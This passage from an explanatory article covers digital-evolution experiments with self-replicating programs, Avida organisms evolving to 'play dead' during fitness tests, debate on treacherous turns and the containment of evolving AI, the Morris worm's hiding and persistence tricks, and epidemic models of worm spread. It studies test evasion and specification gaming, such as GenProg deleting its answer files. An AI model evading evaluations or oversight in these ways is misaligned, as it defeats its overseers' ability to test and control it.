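Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators had to form in stages, from pieces that earlier copying had put together. They cancelled any interaction that joined pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, only somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over the soup. A replicator appeared in 40 per cent of very long runs even when the team forbade copying altogether, so that programs could change only by adding and subtracting 1. Replicators can therefore first appear without interaction,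 but they need it to take over, because a replicator that never meets another program has nothing to write its copy onto.

### Random search in Avida's language

Self-copying programs also turned up unexpectedly in random Avida code. The usual hand-written ancestor, 15 instructions long, is one of about 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> possible programs of that length. Adami and LaBar (2015) calculate in *From Entropy to Information* that 1,000 processors, each testing a million programs a second, would need about 50,000 years to find it. But when they tested a billion random programs of the same length, 58 could copy themselves.

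The calculation about the ancestor is correct but answers the wrong question, because a replicator does not need every one of its 15 instructions. If *N<sub>e</sub>* of *N* possible programs can copy themselves, the number of instructions' worth of information that copying requires is

$$I=-\log_{26}\frac{N_e}{N}$$

where 26 is the number of instructions in the language. For 58 in a billion, *I* is 5.1. The other ten or so places are free to hold almost anything.

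Adami and LaBar then drew another billion programs, this time using each instruction as often as it occurred in the 58 replicators. They found 14,495 replicators, about 250 times as many. Knierim and colleagues later also found, in BFF, that the mix of instructions matters greatly.

In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all 209 billion programs of eight instructions, rather than a sample, and found 914 replicators, or about one in 230 million. They also tested shorter programs, including every one of five, six or seven instructions, and none could copy itself.

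All 914 self-replicators contain the three instructions that allocate memory for an offspring, copy an instruction and separate the offspring from its parent. About three-quarters run a short copying loop inside the program. Most of the rest have no such loop and execute their entire genome repeatedly, using the same copy instruction on each pass. No single mutation turns one kind into the other.

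When C G and colleagues let each replicator evolve alone, only those with the short loop evolved logic functions that were rewarded, so which kind appears first could matter a great deal. But chance mattered much less when they put all 914 replicators into one population. The three genotypes that copied fastest at the start founded the winning lineage in 131 of 200 runs.

Many replicators that arise from random code copy themselves inaccurately. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, re-examined the billion programs of 15 instructions under slightly different settings, which raised the count of replicators from 58 to 75. Only 22 could make exact copies. The other 53 wrote part of the copy in the wrong place every time, even with mutation switched off. Their offspring differed from them but could still reproduce, and their descendants eventually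 included accurate copiers.

### Languages that resist copying

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language in which no replicator has arisen from random code. Its single instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less. In principle SUBLEQ can carry out any computation, but it has no instruction for copying, so a program has to build copying out of subtractions. The shortest replicator the team could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language.

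Random SUBLEQ soups in both versions stayed almost completely random through billions of executions. A particular string of 25 bytes turns up about once in 10<sup>60</sup> random draws, and although many variants of the replicator may work, there are evidently too few for one to arise by chance. When the team planted a replicator, however, its copies often took over quickly.

At the other extreme, the team made a version of the language Forth in which a single byte, if it runs first, copies itself onto the first byte of the neighbouring program. Longer replicators that copied whole programs soon developed from it and took over nearly all of 1,000 soups within 1,000 epochs. When the team adapted the same instructions to a single long memory, with no separate programs and no pairing, no replicator arose. A hand-written one again spread and persisted, so the new layout allowed replication but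 made it harder for a replicator to arise.

In an older experiment, by contrast, replicators existed but could not last. *Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) describes Coreworld, a version of Core War that added mutation and limited how much computation each region of memory could support. The team placed hand-written programs there, including some designed for Core War tournaments, and all of them died out after a number of generations. The replicator they used to start many runs had only eight instructions, but changing any one of them stopped it from copying itself.

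Damaged copies of this replicator became loops that each copied one instruction over and over, filling parts of the memory with it. The outcome varied widely from run to run. In one run, 2,859 of the 3,584 memory cells ended up holding the same comparison instruction.

In other runs, a mixture of two instructions took over. One was MOV, which copies an instruction, and the other was SPL, which starts an additional process. The MOVs copied both kinds of instruction, and the SPLs kept them running. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call these mixtures simple self-replicators, but Rasmussen and colleagues say that the mixtures do not make true copies of themselves. The proportions of the mixture persisted while the order of its instructions kept changing. Errors did little damage because the mixture did not depend on an exact sequence.

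Without a planted replicator, Coreworld mostly produced loops. In one run, 212 of the 220 processes ended up on instructions that sent them back to the same place. They copied nothing but lasted a long time because little in Coreworld could dislodge them.

### Replicators that also had to solve problems

Copying was the only ability that benefited BFF programs. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave programs a second task, calculating a polynomial. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs, written in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor, and divided them among 32 grids. Each grid had its own polynomial, such as 2*n* or *n*<sup>3</sup> + *n*<sup>2</sup> + *n*.

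Before a program could interact with another, the simulator tested it on three inputs. A program that failed had a 30 per cent chance of interacting, while one that passed had a chance of up to 100 per cent, minus a penalty for each step it had used. The score determined only how often a program got the opportunity to copy itself. The program still had to do the copying once the simulator had joined it to a partner.

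Self-copying and the ability to solve polynomials both evolved, but at first self-copying interfered with solving polynomials. The earliest successful replicators were chains of instruction pairs, each of which loaded two bytes and pushed them into the partner's memory. A chain that copied 32 bytes took up all 32 bytes and left no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved polynomials fell as these replicators spread.

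Later replicators used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies an entire block of memory. They needed as few as four bytes for copying and could use the rest for calculation. As they took over, the number of solved polynomials recovered and then grew.

LDIR replicators also took over when the team removed the polynomials, because mutations broke the chains more often. But the takeover was slower, even though removing the test let every selected program interact. Cicala and colleagues then disabled LDIR and two similar instructions. Replicators evolved that built their own loop around a one-byte copy instruction. These looping replicators consistently took over when programs had polynomials to solve, but without polynomials the change was still incomplete after ten million epochs. The pressure to calculate had therefore changed how programs copied themselves, although the test never measured copying.

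When programs were penalized for using many steps, most evolved to halt once they had the answer. In a minority of runs, some halted only during the test. These programs halted when one of the processor's registers was nonzero. That register held the input during a test, and 15 of the 16 possible inputs were nonzero, but it always started at zero during an interaction. The programs therefore answered quickly in tests and kept running when they had a partner to copy themselves onto.

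These programs had a branch that depended on one number. The branch spread because it gave the programs that carried it more chances to interact. Someone who saw only the programs' behaviour, and not their code, might say that they knew when they were being tested.

Programs that had to evolve their own copying solved fewer of the harder polynomials than programs in a control experiment, where the simulator copied them exactly and they could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic. The self-copying programs did reach the same solutions by a wider variety of routes, though.

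### How much the experimenters supplied

A uniform random search finds about one replicator per 29 million programs in BFF and one per 17 million 15-instruction programs in Avida. At a million programs a second, either search would take less than a minute. In that sense copying arises easily, and the first replicator can arise without a designer or selection for copying. But the rates depend on the language. Adami and LaBar point out that if a single instruction meant "copy the whole program", replicators would be trivial to find.

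None of the languages has a single instruction for self-copying, but several come close. Avida has instructions for allocating an offspring's memory and splitting the offspring off. The Z80 has LDIR, which copies blocks of data, and the simulator's starting conditions supply most of the values it needs. A four-byte replicator sets one register to 32, the address where its partner begins, and then runs LDIR. The simulator has already set the source address to zero, where the replicator itself begins. The starting conditions also helped the early chains, because the simulator started the Z80's stack at the far end of the joined memory, so anything a program pushed landed inside its partner.

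The simulator in the paired soups also handles most of the practical work of reproduction. It brings two programs together, lets the first overwrite the second, cuts the result at the right place and later runs the copy as a separate program. Knierim and colleagues found that replicators can appear without interaction but need it to take over, so whether a replicator that arises by chance spreads depends on how the simulator brings programs together.

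Cotler and colleagues built a mathematical example of a world that can run any computation but cannot support self-replication. In it, many small computing heads move along a line of cells. A head stops for good if it comes close to another head or enters a cell that another has marked. Each head can run any computation inside its own territory, but no information passes between heads, which prevents replication.

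## Case reports of evolved programs that defeated their experimenters' limits

Some of the programs that Cicala and colleagues evolved halted early only during tests. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, had seen much the same behaviour more than twenty years earlier, while trying to stop a population from adapting. His account appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), in which Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected first-hand reports of evolution experiments that had surprised the people running them. They asked for reports on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Most such stories had circulated only by word of mouth. A researcher who finds that a program has exploited a bug usually fixes the bug, reruns the experiment and publishes the second result.

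### Ofria's attempt to stop adaptation

Muehlhauser (2021) writes in *Treacherous turns in the wild* that the episode was part of the research behind the "survival of the flattest" experiments. At high mutation rates, an Avida lineage could do better either by performing more of the rewarded logic tasks, which let it copy itself faster, or by becoming less vulnerable to mutation. Ofria wanted to study the second effect without the first. Blocking one class of mutation was a reasonable thing to try in Avida. Ofria and Wilke describe another experiment that undid every neutral mutation and left the helpful and harmful ones alone.

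Ofria had the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and left the rest in the population.

Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment supplied the same input numbers every time, and that some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers. Their measured rate was zero, no faster than any parent's, so they passed the test. In the population, they received other numbers and copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

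Ofria's earlier account to the science writer Carl Zimmer differs in one detail. In Zimmer (2005), the organisms "stopped processing numbers" when tested, which suggests that they skipped the rewarded tasks but may have kept copying. If so, they would have looked like ordinary slow copiers, whereas organisms that stopped copying would have looked sterile, and Ofria could have caught them by also deleting anything that failed to copy. Neither account includes the evolved code, so it's hard to say which is right.

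Recognising the test need not have taken much machinery, since a single branch was enough in Cicala and colleagues' programs.

Ofria next drew the test inputs at random, from the same distribution that organisms met in the population. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could use the task to copy itself faster. The randomness may have come from the inputs, since a program that does a task only for certain numbers will do it unpredictably when the numbers are random.

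Ofria finally succeeded by dropping the separate test. He instead tracked copying rates along each lineage in the population itself, and deleted any running organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

### A model of partial concealment

A small model shows why doing a task only sometimes can pay. It is an illustration and does not reconstruct Ofria's settings. Suppose that the system tests every newborn once and deletes it if it does the task during the test. An organism does the task with probability *p*, in the test and afterwards alike, so it passes with probability 1 − *p*. Doing the task all the time would multiply its copying speed by 1 + *g*, and doing it a share *p* of the time multiplies the speed by 1 + *gp*. Its growth, compared with that of an organism that never does the task, is then

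$$(1-p)(1+gp)$$

If *g* = 2, the task triples copying speed. An organism that always does the task never survives the test. One that does it half the time does no better than one that never does it, because the losses in testing cancel the gain in speed. The best value of *p* is 0.25, which gives 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, against 1 for never doing the task. With this advantage of 12.5 per cent per generation, the ratio of organisms that do the task a quarter of the time to those that never do it doubles about every six generations.

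An organism that could recognise the test and do the task everywhere else would have a growth of 3. Randomising the inputs cuts the advantage of evasion in the model from 200 per cent to 12.5 per cent, which fits Ofria's report that the change helped but did not solve the problem.

For other values of *g*, the best *p* is (*g* − 1)/2*g*. This is positive only when *g* is above 1, which means the task more than doubles copying speed. With a smaller gain, organisms that occasionally do the task still sometimes pass the test, but they lose more offspring to it than they gain from copying faster. Organisms that never do the task then win, so even a leaky test can be good enough.

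Testing each newborn twice, on independent inputs, raises that threshold. The first factor becomes (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>, and at *g* = 2 the best policy is never to do the task. Repeating a test on the same fixed inputs would not help against organisms that recognise them. Ofria's system tested only mutants, which lowers the threshold. If half of all newborns escape testing, any task that raises copying speed by more than 50 per cent is worth doing at least occasionally.

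### Why removal favours evasion, and when it works anyway

Ofria meant to select against fast copying, but his system deleted only organisms that copied fast in the test. Selection could therefore favor any heritable variation that made organisms copy slowly in the test but fast elsewhere. Similarly, wherever a measurement triggers removal, among variants with the unwanted trait, those that show it least when measured leave the most descendants.

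In *Evolvable AI* (2026), a paper about AI systems that might one day evolve, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels compare this with drug resistance. They argue that an imperfect containment measure is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", because it selects most strongly for whatever evades it. Widespread use of antibiotics promotes resistance in this way, and they expect attempts to control evolving software to do the same "unless 100% efficient". Boudry quotes the passage at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds pesticides as a second example and concludes that human control over the reproduction of such systems must be "absolute and complete".

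The direction of the effect seems right, but the condition is too strict. Imperfect removal does favour variants that evade it over similar variants that don't. Whether the evaders then take over depends on how much evasion disadvantages them in other ways, as the case of *g* below 1 shows.

The outcome also depends on whether a program that can evade removal appears before the population dies out. Suppose that 1,000 programs each make three copies and then disappear, and that a clean-up program catches 80 per cent of the copies in every generation. Each program leaves 0.6 successors on average, so the population dies out after making about 7,500 copies. Now suppose that some mutants are harder to find, and the clean-up catches only 60 per cent of their copies. Each mutant then leaves 1.2 successors on average, so their numbers can grow. If one copy in a million is such a mutant, the population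 will almost certainly die out before one appears. If one in a thousand is, seven or eight will appear, and the population will probably recover. Eradication is rare in practice. Boudry notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated.

Ofria's last method succeeded for another reason. He measured copying in the population itself, so an organism could lower its measured rate only by copying more slowly, which was what he wanted. This method works only for someone who can watch every organism all the time, as the owner of a simulated world can.

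A trait can also survive selection against it without escaping notice. In another anecdote, researchers used Aevol, a simulator of evolving genomes, to let individuals evolve to secrete a molecule that benefits their neighbours. They then made secreting it reduce an individual's own fitness more. Most populations soon lost the genes for secretion, but some kept them, and did so consistently when the researchers reran this second stage from the same starting population. In those populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes essential to metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion was likely to damage metabolism too.

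### Unplanned copying and badly written scores

Two more cases in the collection involve programs that copy themselves. In the first, reviewers of a paper on Avida noticed that its populations fell into two groups, one with genomes of about 50 instructions, like the ancestor's, and one with genomes about twice as long. The ancestor copies its genome in a loop, one instruction per pass, and checks after each pass whether it has copied the last one. In the lineages that produced the longer genomes, a mutation had added a second copy instruction to the loop, so they checked only after copying every two instructions.

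The loop copies instructions in pairs and checks for the end of the genome only after each pair, which makes no difference if the genome has an even length. In a genome of 51 instructions, the last instruction is the first half of a pair, so the loop copies one more before it checks and has already passed the end. It then copies the whole genome again and stops at 102 instructions, where the end falls on the second half of a pair. The Avida team had known that duplication was possible in principle, but nobody had intended it to happen this way.

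The second case is almost the reverse of Ofria's, in which he could not stop his organisms from adapting. Researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, expecting this to help them adapt. Instead, the organisms evolved a mutation rate of zero and stopped adapting. In the short run, a lineage that mutates less leaves more working offspring, even though it cannot improve later without mutation.

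In many of the best-known anecdotes in the collection, the evolved creature or program instead scored well without doing what the experimenters wanted. In 1994 Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average speed over the ground, hoping for walkers, and got tall rigid bodies that fell over. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, had to fix a program that sometimes failed to sort lists. It produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another GenProg experiment, a program deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which it and all its competitors got perfect scores.

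Software copied whichever of these creatures and programs scored well; they did not copy themselves. The score did not measure what its author wanted. Lehman and colleagues also class Ofria's case as a misspecified fitness function, which is partly right, since his test was badly specified too. But fast copiers would still spread without his test, because they copy themselves faster, whereas nothing would favour a creature that falls over if the speed score were removed. Ofria's test worked against an existing selection pressure, which came partly from Avida's rewards. Anyone trying to remove a self-copying program from a network is in the same position. Ray had already made this distinction when he wrote that organisms bred to a set score "are not free to invent their own fitness functions".

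### Whether "playing dead" is deception

Ofria told Zimmer that the organisms, when they found themselves in a test, "said, 'Let's play dead'". Deception can be functional or intentional. A trait is functionally deceptive if it gives an observer a false result and has spread because it does. A hoverfly that looks like a wasp deceives birds in this way. Intentional deception requires more, because the deceiver must represent what the observer will believe and act to make that belief false.

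Boudry and Müller's team disagree about much else, but they agree that blind evolution can produce functional deception without intentional deception. As a standard of evidence, Boudry adds that deceptive variants must outcompete honest ones over many generations, and that the deceptiveness must be heritable and raise fitness in the environment where selection actually happens. As far as Ofria's account goes, the organisms that stopped copying in his first test meet that standard.

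Nothing in Ofria's account suggests that the organisms acted with intention. An organism that represented the test as a threat might have found some other sign of it when he changed the inputs. Ofria instead describes a different habit spreading through the population over generations, which is how simple evolved replicators respond to a new danger.

Muehlhauser presents the case as a real "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had in mind an AI system intelligent enough to realise that behaving well under observation would serve its own aims later. Muehlhauser's wider definition covers any system that learns to detect when someone is testing it, hides its undesired properties during the test and shows them afterwards. The first evaders fit this definition if "learns" can mean a change in a population, since no single organism learned anything. The second group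 doesn't fit, because an organism that does a task at random half the time has not detected the test and behaves no differently in it. It passes when it happens not to do the task during the test, and the test records that behaviour accurately.

That second group may be the more troubling one for anyone who relies on testing, because it doesn't depend on recognising a test. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and his co-authors raise the related worry that evaluation of complex AI systems will be "phenotypic", meaning that it examines behaviour rather than the mechanism behind it, and so can miss rare failures.

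### What anecdotes chosen for surprise can establish

The 32 stories that Lehman and colleagues collected can't show that surprise is common in digital evolution, because they asked for surprising stories and picked the best. Nobody knows how many other experiments went as expected. They nevertheless conclude that the number and variety of the stories suggest surprise is common. They reasonably define surprise as an outcome far from what the experimenter expected, so it depends partly on the experimenter. They suggest surveying practitioners to measure how often it happens.

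Still, one sound case is enough to show that something is possible. Ofria's account is first-hand, and his repeated attempts at a fix make a simple misreading less likely. But it is a recollection, it does not say how many runs showed the effect, and the two published versions differ on what the organisms stopped doing. Cicala and colleagues' result is better evidence on these points because they traced the code and reported that the behaviour arose in a minority of runs. Collections of anecdotes leave out such figures. To get one for Ofria's case, researchers would have to run each version of his test dozens of times and count the populations in which copying rates rose.

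## The Morris worm of 1988, whose persistence was written in

The Avida organisms that evaded Charles Ofria's tests acquired that ability through mutation and selection. The worm that spread across the Internet on 2 November 1988 also evaded the people trying to remove it, but its author, Robert Tappan Morris, had written its methods into the code. Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University. His father was the Robert Morris whose 44-cell species had ended the Darwin game at Bell Laboratories in 1961.

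Self-copying programs had moved between computers before the Morris worm. Around 1980, researchers at Xerox built worms to do useful work across many machines, and they lost control of a few during tests. But Spafford writes in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that Morris's worm was the first major attack on computers across a whole network.

In *United States v. Morris*, the ruling on Morris's appeal, Newman (1991) describes Morris's purpose as showing how weak network security was. Morris wanted the worm to spread widely, use little computer time and attract no attention. The code is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. In *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988) found no instructions to damage files. He found a routine meant to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley about one time in 15, but a coding mistake kept it from working. He concluded that the author had designed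 the worm to infect as many machines as possible and to be hard to track and stop.

### Release, spread and removal

Cornell's mail logs show somebody testing one of the worm's methods of attack starting on 19 October. On 2 November, Morris released the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to disguise where it came from.

The worm could run only on Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers, and only under versions of the Unix operating system from Berkeley. It got in through flaws in two standard network programs, by guessing passwords, and by using lists of computers that trusted one another. A short starter program then fetched the rest of the worm from the attacking machine, built a working copy and ran it. The new copy then looked for more machines. The worm's first password guesses included the user's account name, the name doubled and the name reversed.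 Seeley notes in *A Tour of the Worm* that the worm's author had drawn on a published paper about Unix security. Morris's father co-wrote that paper, which recommends exactly these guesses.

The worm reached MIT by about 6 p.m. Eastern time and Stanford by 9 p.m. Before midnight it had reached Berkeley, Princeton, Maryland and Utah. Morris soon saw that it was spreading much faster than he had expected, but he had given it no command that would stop it. He phoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. with three steps for blocking the worm. The warning took almost two days to reach its mailing list because a mail relay had shut down to keep the worm out.

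Programmers at Berkeley and MIT had meanwhile captured copies. Just before 6 a.m., Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out a repair for the mail program and suggested renaming the compiler, which the worm needed to build itself on each new machine. Staff at Purdue University found a simpler defence that afternoon. The worm built its program under the name "sh" in one directory, so an administrator could block it by creating a folder there with the same name. Most sites were clean within two days, and most machines were back on the network by 8 November.

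### How many machines, and what happened to Morris

Nobody counted the infected machines. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) traces the usual figure of 6,000 to a television interview on the evening of 3 November. Two MIT officials told a Boston news crew that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 per cent of the 2,000 at MIT. Reporters then applied the 10 per cent to the whole network. Eichin and Rochlis, who helped to analyse the worm at MIT, call that rate "a pure guess".

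Some reports then turned the estimate into "at least 6,000". *Computer Security* (1989), by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, gives "up to 6,000". Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, puts the share of machines infected at less than 5 per cent, which is under 3,000. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, puts it at one in 20 or more, which is at least 3,000. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than a few thousand.

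Estimates of the cost vary even more. An anti-virus trade association put it at $96 million, which Cornell's commission of inquiry called grossly exaggerated. According to Virus Bulletin's *Morris Sentenced*, most knowledgeable observers accepted Spafford's figure of $200,000. The GAO found that the worm had taken up computing and staff time but had done no permanent damage.

Cornell suspended Morris for at least a year. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and in May 1990 a federal judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,000. He appealed, arguing in part that prosecutors should have had to prove that he meant to stop people from using their computers. In March 1991 the appeal court upheld the conviction. It held that prosecutors only had to prove that he had intentionally entered the computers without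 authorisation, so it did not need to decide whether he had intended the disruption.

### Features that look like self-preservation

As soon as it started, the worm changed its name in the machine's list of running programs to "sh", the name of an ordinary command interpreter. A few entries with that name would not look odd to an administrator. The worm erased the record of how it had been started, read its files into memory in scrambled form and deleted them from the disk. It also turned off the feature that saves a program's memory when it crashes, so a crash would not leave investigators a copy to study.

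About every three minutes, the worm split into two identical processes, and the older one exited. The remaining process had a new identification number and no record of processor time used, so it was harder to find and looked as though it had just started. It also regained the priority that Unix takes away from programs that have run for a long time. The technique did not always work, and Spafford saw copies at Purdue that had built up more than 600 seconds of processor time.

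Because the worm hid by leaving no file on the disk, restarting a computer removed it. According to Newman, Morris had counted on this to keep copies from building up, because most computers restarted every week or two. On 3 November, though, restarting helped little. Copies on other machines reinfected the computer within minutes, so the worm persisted on the network even as restarts removed individual copies.

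### The one-in-seven rule

Morris also wanted to avoid running several copies on one machine, since they would slow it down and give the worm away. But if the worm stayed off any machine that already had a copy, administrators could protect themselves by faking one. The one-in-seven rule was his answer to this, and the accounts of how it worked differ:

| | Newman's ruling | Spafford, and Eichin and Rochlis, from the code |
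|---|---|---|
| When the check takes place | Before the worm copies itself to the machine | After the new copy is already running there |
| What happens if there is another copy | The worm does not copy itself | The two copies draw lots, and the loser exits later |
| Where one in seven comes in | Every seventh "yes" is ignored | Each new copy has a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check |

The code supports the second version. Spafford worked from three reconstructions of the program, one of which compiled into something almost identical to the original. A new copy of the worm first tried to infect at least one other machine. Then, six times out of seven, it checked for a copy already running on its own machine. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers, and whether the sum was odd or even decided which one had to quit. The remaining one in seven copies, which Spafford calls "immortal",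 never checked and never took part in a later draw. Eichin and Rochlis tested the check by running a program that carried it out, and Seeley describes the same procedure.

On average, both versions leave one extra copy for every seven attempts. But every successful attempt started another copy, which ran for a while even if it lost the draw. The ruling understates this copying because it implies that six attempts in seven put nothing on an infected machine.

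The accounts largely agree about the motive. Spafford inferred from the code alone that the rule was probably there to defeat a fake copy, and the ruling gives the same reason. Seeley suggests it was a precaution against a real copy that had frozen and could not answer properly. A fake copy could have waited for the newcomer's number and then chosen a reply that made the newcomer lose every time.

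### How the copies piled up

Suppose 70 attempts succeed on a machine that already has the worm. On average, ten of the new copies skip the check and stay. If the check works perfectly, the draws leave only one of the others. The number of immortal copies varies by chance, usually between about 4 and 16, but it can't fall until somebody kills them or restarts the machine.

Whether that matters depends on how often attempts arrive. At one a day, a machine that restarted every two weeks would never have more than about two immortal copies, but at 150 a day it would have more than 20 by the end of the first day. Morris's ratio might have been tolerable at the rate of reinfection he expected, but Seeley reports that one site at Utah received nearly 150 attacks on 3 November through the mail program alone.

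Seeley also recorded what happened to the main computer in Utah's computer science department. Its load, the average number of jobs waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of the evening. It reached 5 about half an hour after the infection and 16 after 72 minutes. Five minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 processes and became unusable. An administrator killed the worms, but within about 20 minutes the load was 27. He then shut the machine down, but half an hour later the load was 37, even though he was still killing worms.

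Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of such overloads. At Utah, however, it would have taken about 700 arrivals in 77 minutes, or nine a minute, to produce 100 immortal copies. Other faults probably did much of the damage:

- **Slow exits:** A copy that lost the draw kept running until it had collected its lists of machines and users and tried at least ten dictionary words against every password. It went on attacking other machines in the meantime.
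- **Failed checks:** Any error during the check also made a copy immortal. If several copies started within a few seconds of one another, only one could listen for newcomers, and the others dropped out of the draws for good.
- **No shared record:** A new copy did not receive its parent's list of infected machines, so it often attacked the machine it had just come from.

The check required two copies to exchange their numbers within a time limit, which they often missed on an overloaded machine. As copies accumulated, the check failed more often, allowing still more to accumulate. Orman writes that a hundred or more could be running on one computer.

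### What Morris foresaw and what he missed

Persistence-seeking behaviour can come from a programmer, from selection or from a system's own reasoning about its aims. In the Morris worm, it came from the programmer. Each copy passed on the files it had received unaltered. Some copies did last longer than others, because each had a one-in-seven chance of being immortal, which exempted it from the random draws that made other copies quit. Immortal copies therefore accumulated on crowded machines. But their offspring were no more likely to be immortal than any other copy, so the difference was not heritable and the worm did not meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution.

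The worm may have had a goal of some kind. It kept a list of other computers, marked which ones it had infected, and tried one method after another on a target until something worked. That is close to representing a state and choosing actions to bring it about, as a chess program does with checkmate. But the state was the infection of other machines. The worm had no representation of its own survival, and it hid in the same way whether or not anyone was looking for it.

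The defences people tried show that the worm had prepared responses but no understanding of danger. Morris had foreseen a fake copy and written a response to it, but he had not foreseen a folder named "sh". When the worm encountered one, it kept trying to build its program under a name it could not use, and Eichin and Rochlis note that these futile attempts still took up processor time. A system that could work out why it was failing would have picked another name. The worm was written to do so if an old file was in the way, but its test for old files did not recognise folders.

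Morris also failed to foresee that the rule meant to protect the worm from removal would help overload the machines, which led administrators to notice the worm and remove it. Spafford warned against assuming that the overload was an accident, and mentions that Cornell's investigators had found comments in Morris's code that suggested worse intentions. Still, someone who wanted to clog the network would have had little reason to include a check for other copies. Spafford had earlier taken that check as a sign that the author did not understand how the program would spread, rather than that he did not care. Morris's attempt to send out a warning also suggests that he did not intend the overload.

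The result resembles that of Animal, the guessing game that filled a company's disks because a programmer wanted everyone to have the same version. In both cases, a rule that seemed harmless for one copy caused trouble when thousands of copies followed it. Even if the worm had been able to vary, selection might not have corrected Morris's ratio. On a crowded machine, a variant that always skipped the check would have outlasted one that sometimes lost the draw, though it would also have made the whole population easier to notice. Because the worm could not vary, the ratio stayed at one in seven for as long as the worm survived. Network monitors recorded its last infection attempts in early December.

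## How worms and viruses have spread, survived and fought one another since 1988

The Morris worm disappeared from the Internet about a month after its release because administrators cleaned and protected machines faster than it could infect new ones. Conficker, a Windows worm from 2008, was still on nearly a million machines six years later, even though its makers had abandoned it. A standard epidemic model helps explain the difference.

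### Infection against cleaning

Suppose that any machine can reach any other, and that each infected machine makes *b* successful attacks a day while the rest are healthy. People clean infected machines at a rate of *d* a day, and a cleaned machine can catch the worm again. If *i* is the infected share of all machines, then

$$\frac{di}{dt}=b\,i(1-i)-d\,i$$

The factor 1 − *i* appears because only attacks on healthy machines add to the total. The worm persists only if *b* exceeds *d*, and it then settles at the share where new infections balance cleaning:

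$$i^*=1-\frac{d}{b}$$

If *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, a worm that starts on 1 per cent of machines doubles every 1.7 days at first, passes 40 per cent on the eleventh day and levels off at 80 per cent. If people clean machines faster, so that *d* = 0.6, the infected share at least halves every week and the worm dies out, however many machines were infected at first. The epidemic threshold is the point at which *b* equals *d*.

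The final share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so a routine that halves *d* by hiding the worm raises that share as much as a search routine that doubles *b*.

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM extended epidemic models to computer viruses in 1991. Their model used a random network with one-way links, according to *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007). A follow-up, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), compared such models with incidents in a large population of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many fell below the epidemic threshold, the rate of spread needed to cause an epidemic. The successful ones spread more slowly than exponentially, which the paper explained by the local exchange of software. If people swap disks with the same few colleagues, a virus soon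 reaches machines that are already infected.

### What uneven networks change

Real viruses also infected very few machines, which is hard to explain with the simple model. In that model, a virus settles at 1 per cent of machines only if the cleaning rate is 99 per cent of the infection rate. The virus dies out if cleaning is slightly faster, and infects most machines if cleaning is much slower. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani thought it very unlikely that every surviving virus happened to be just above the threshold for survival.

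They suggested that the network was responsible. Many viruses travelled by e-mail, and they argued that the connections between people who exchange e-mail resemble those of the Internet, where most nodes have few links and a few have enormous numbers. They simulated networks of this type with up to 8.5 million nodes and an average of six links each. Let *λ* be the rate at which a virus crosses a single link, divided by the cleaning rate. In an even network with six links per node, the simple model puts the threshold at *λ* = 1/6, or about 0.17. In the uneven network they found no threshold at all. For small *λ*, the infected share is roughly

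$$2e^{-1/(3\lambda)}$$

which gives 7 per cent at *λ* = 0.1 and only a quarter of 1 per cent at *λ* = 0.05. In an even network with the same average number of links, both viruses would die out.

A rough calculation shows how the hubs keep such a weak virus going. At *λ* = 0.05, an infected machine with six links infects about 0.3 others before somebody cleans it. A hub with 600 links infects nearly 30. Each of those has about a one-in-twenty chance of reinfecting the hub before being cleaned, so the hub is reinfected 1.4 times on average. Cleaning the hub once therefore achieves little unless somebody also protects it from reinfection.

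Strictly, the result holds only for a network of unlimited size, since the largest hub in any real network has a finite number of links. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* adds that it also depends on how quickly highly connected nodes become rare. If they are rare enough, the network behaves like one whose links are spread evenly. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* gives an example in which immunising 20 per cent of the hubs prevented infection. The simple model probably better suits a worm that tries Internet addresses without using anybody's e-mail contacts.

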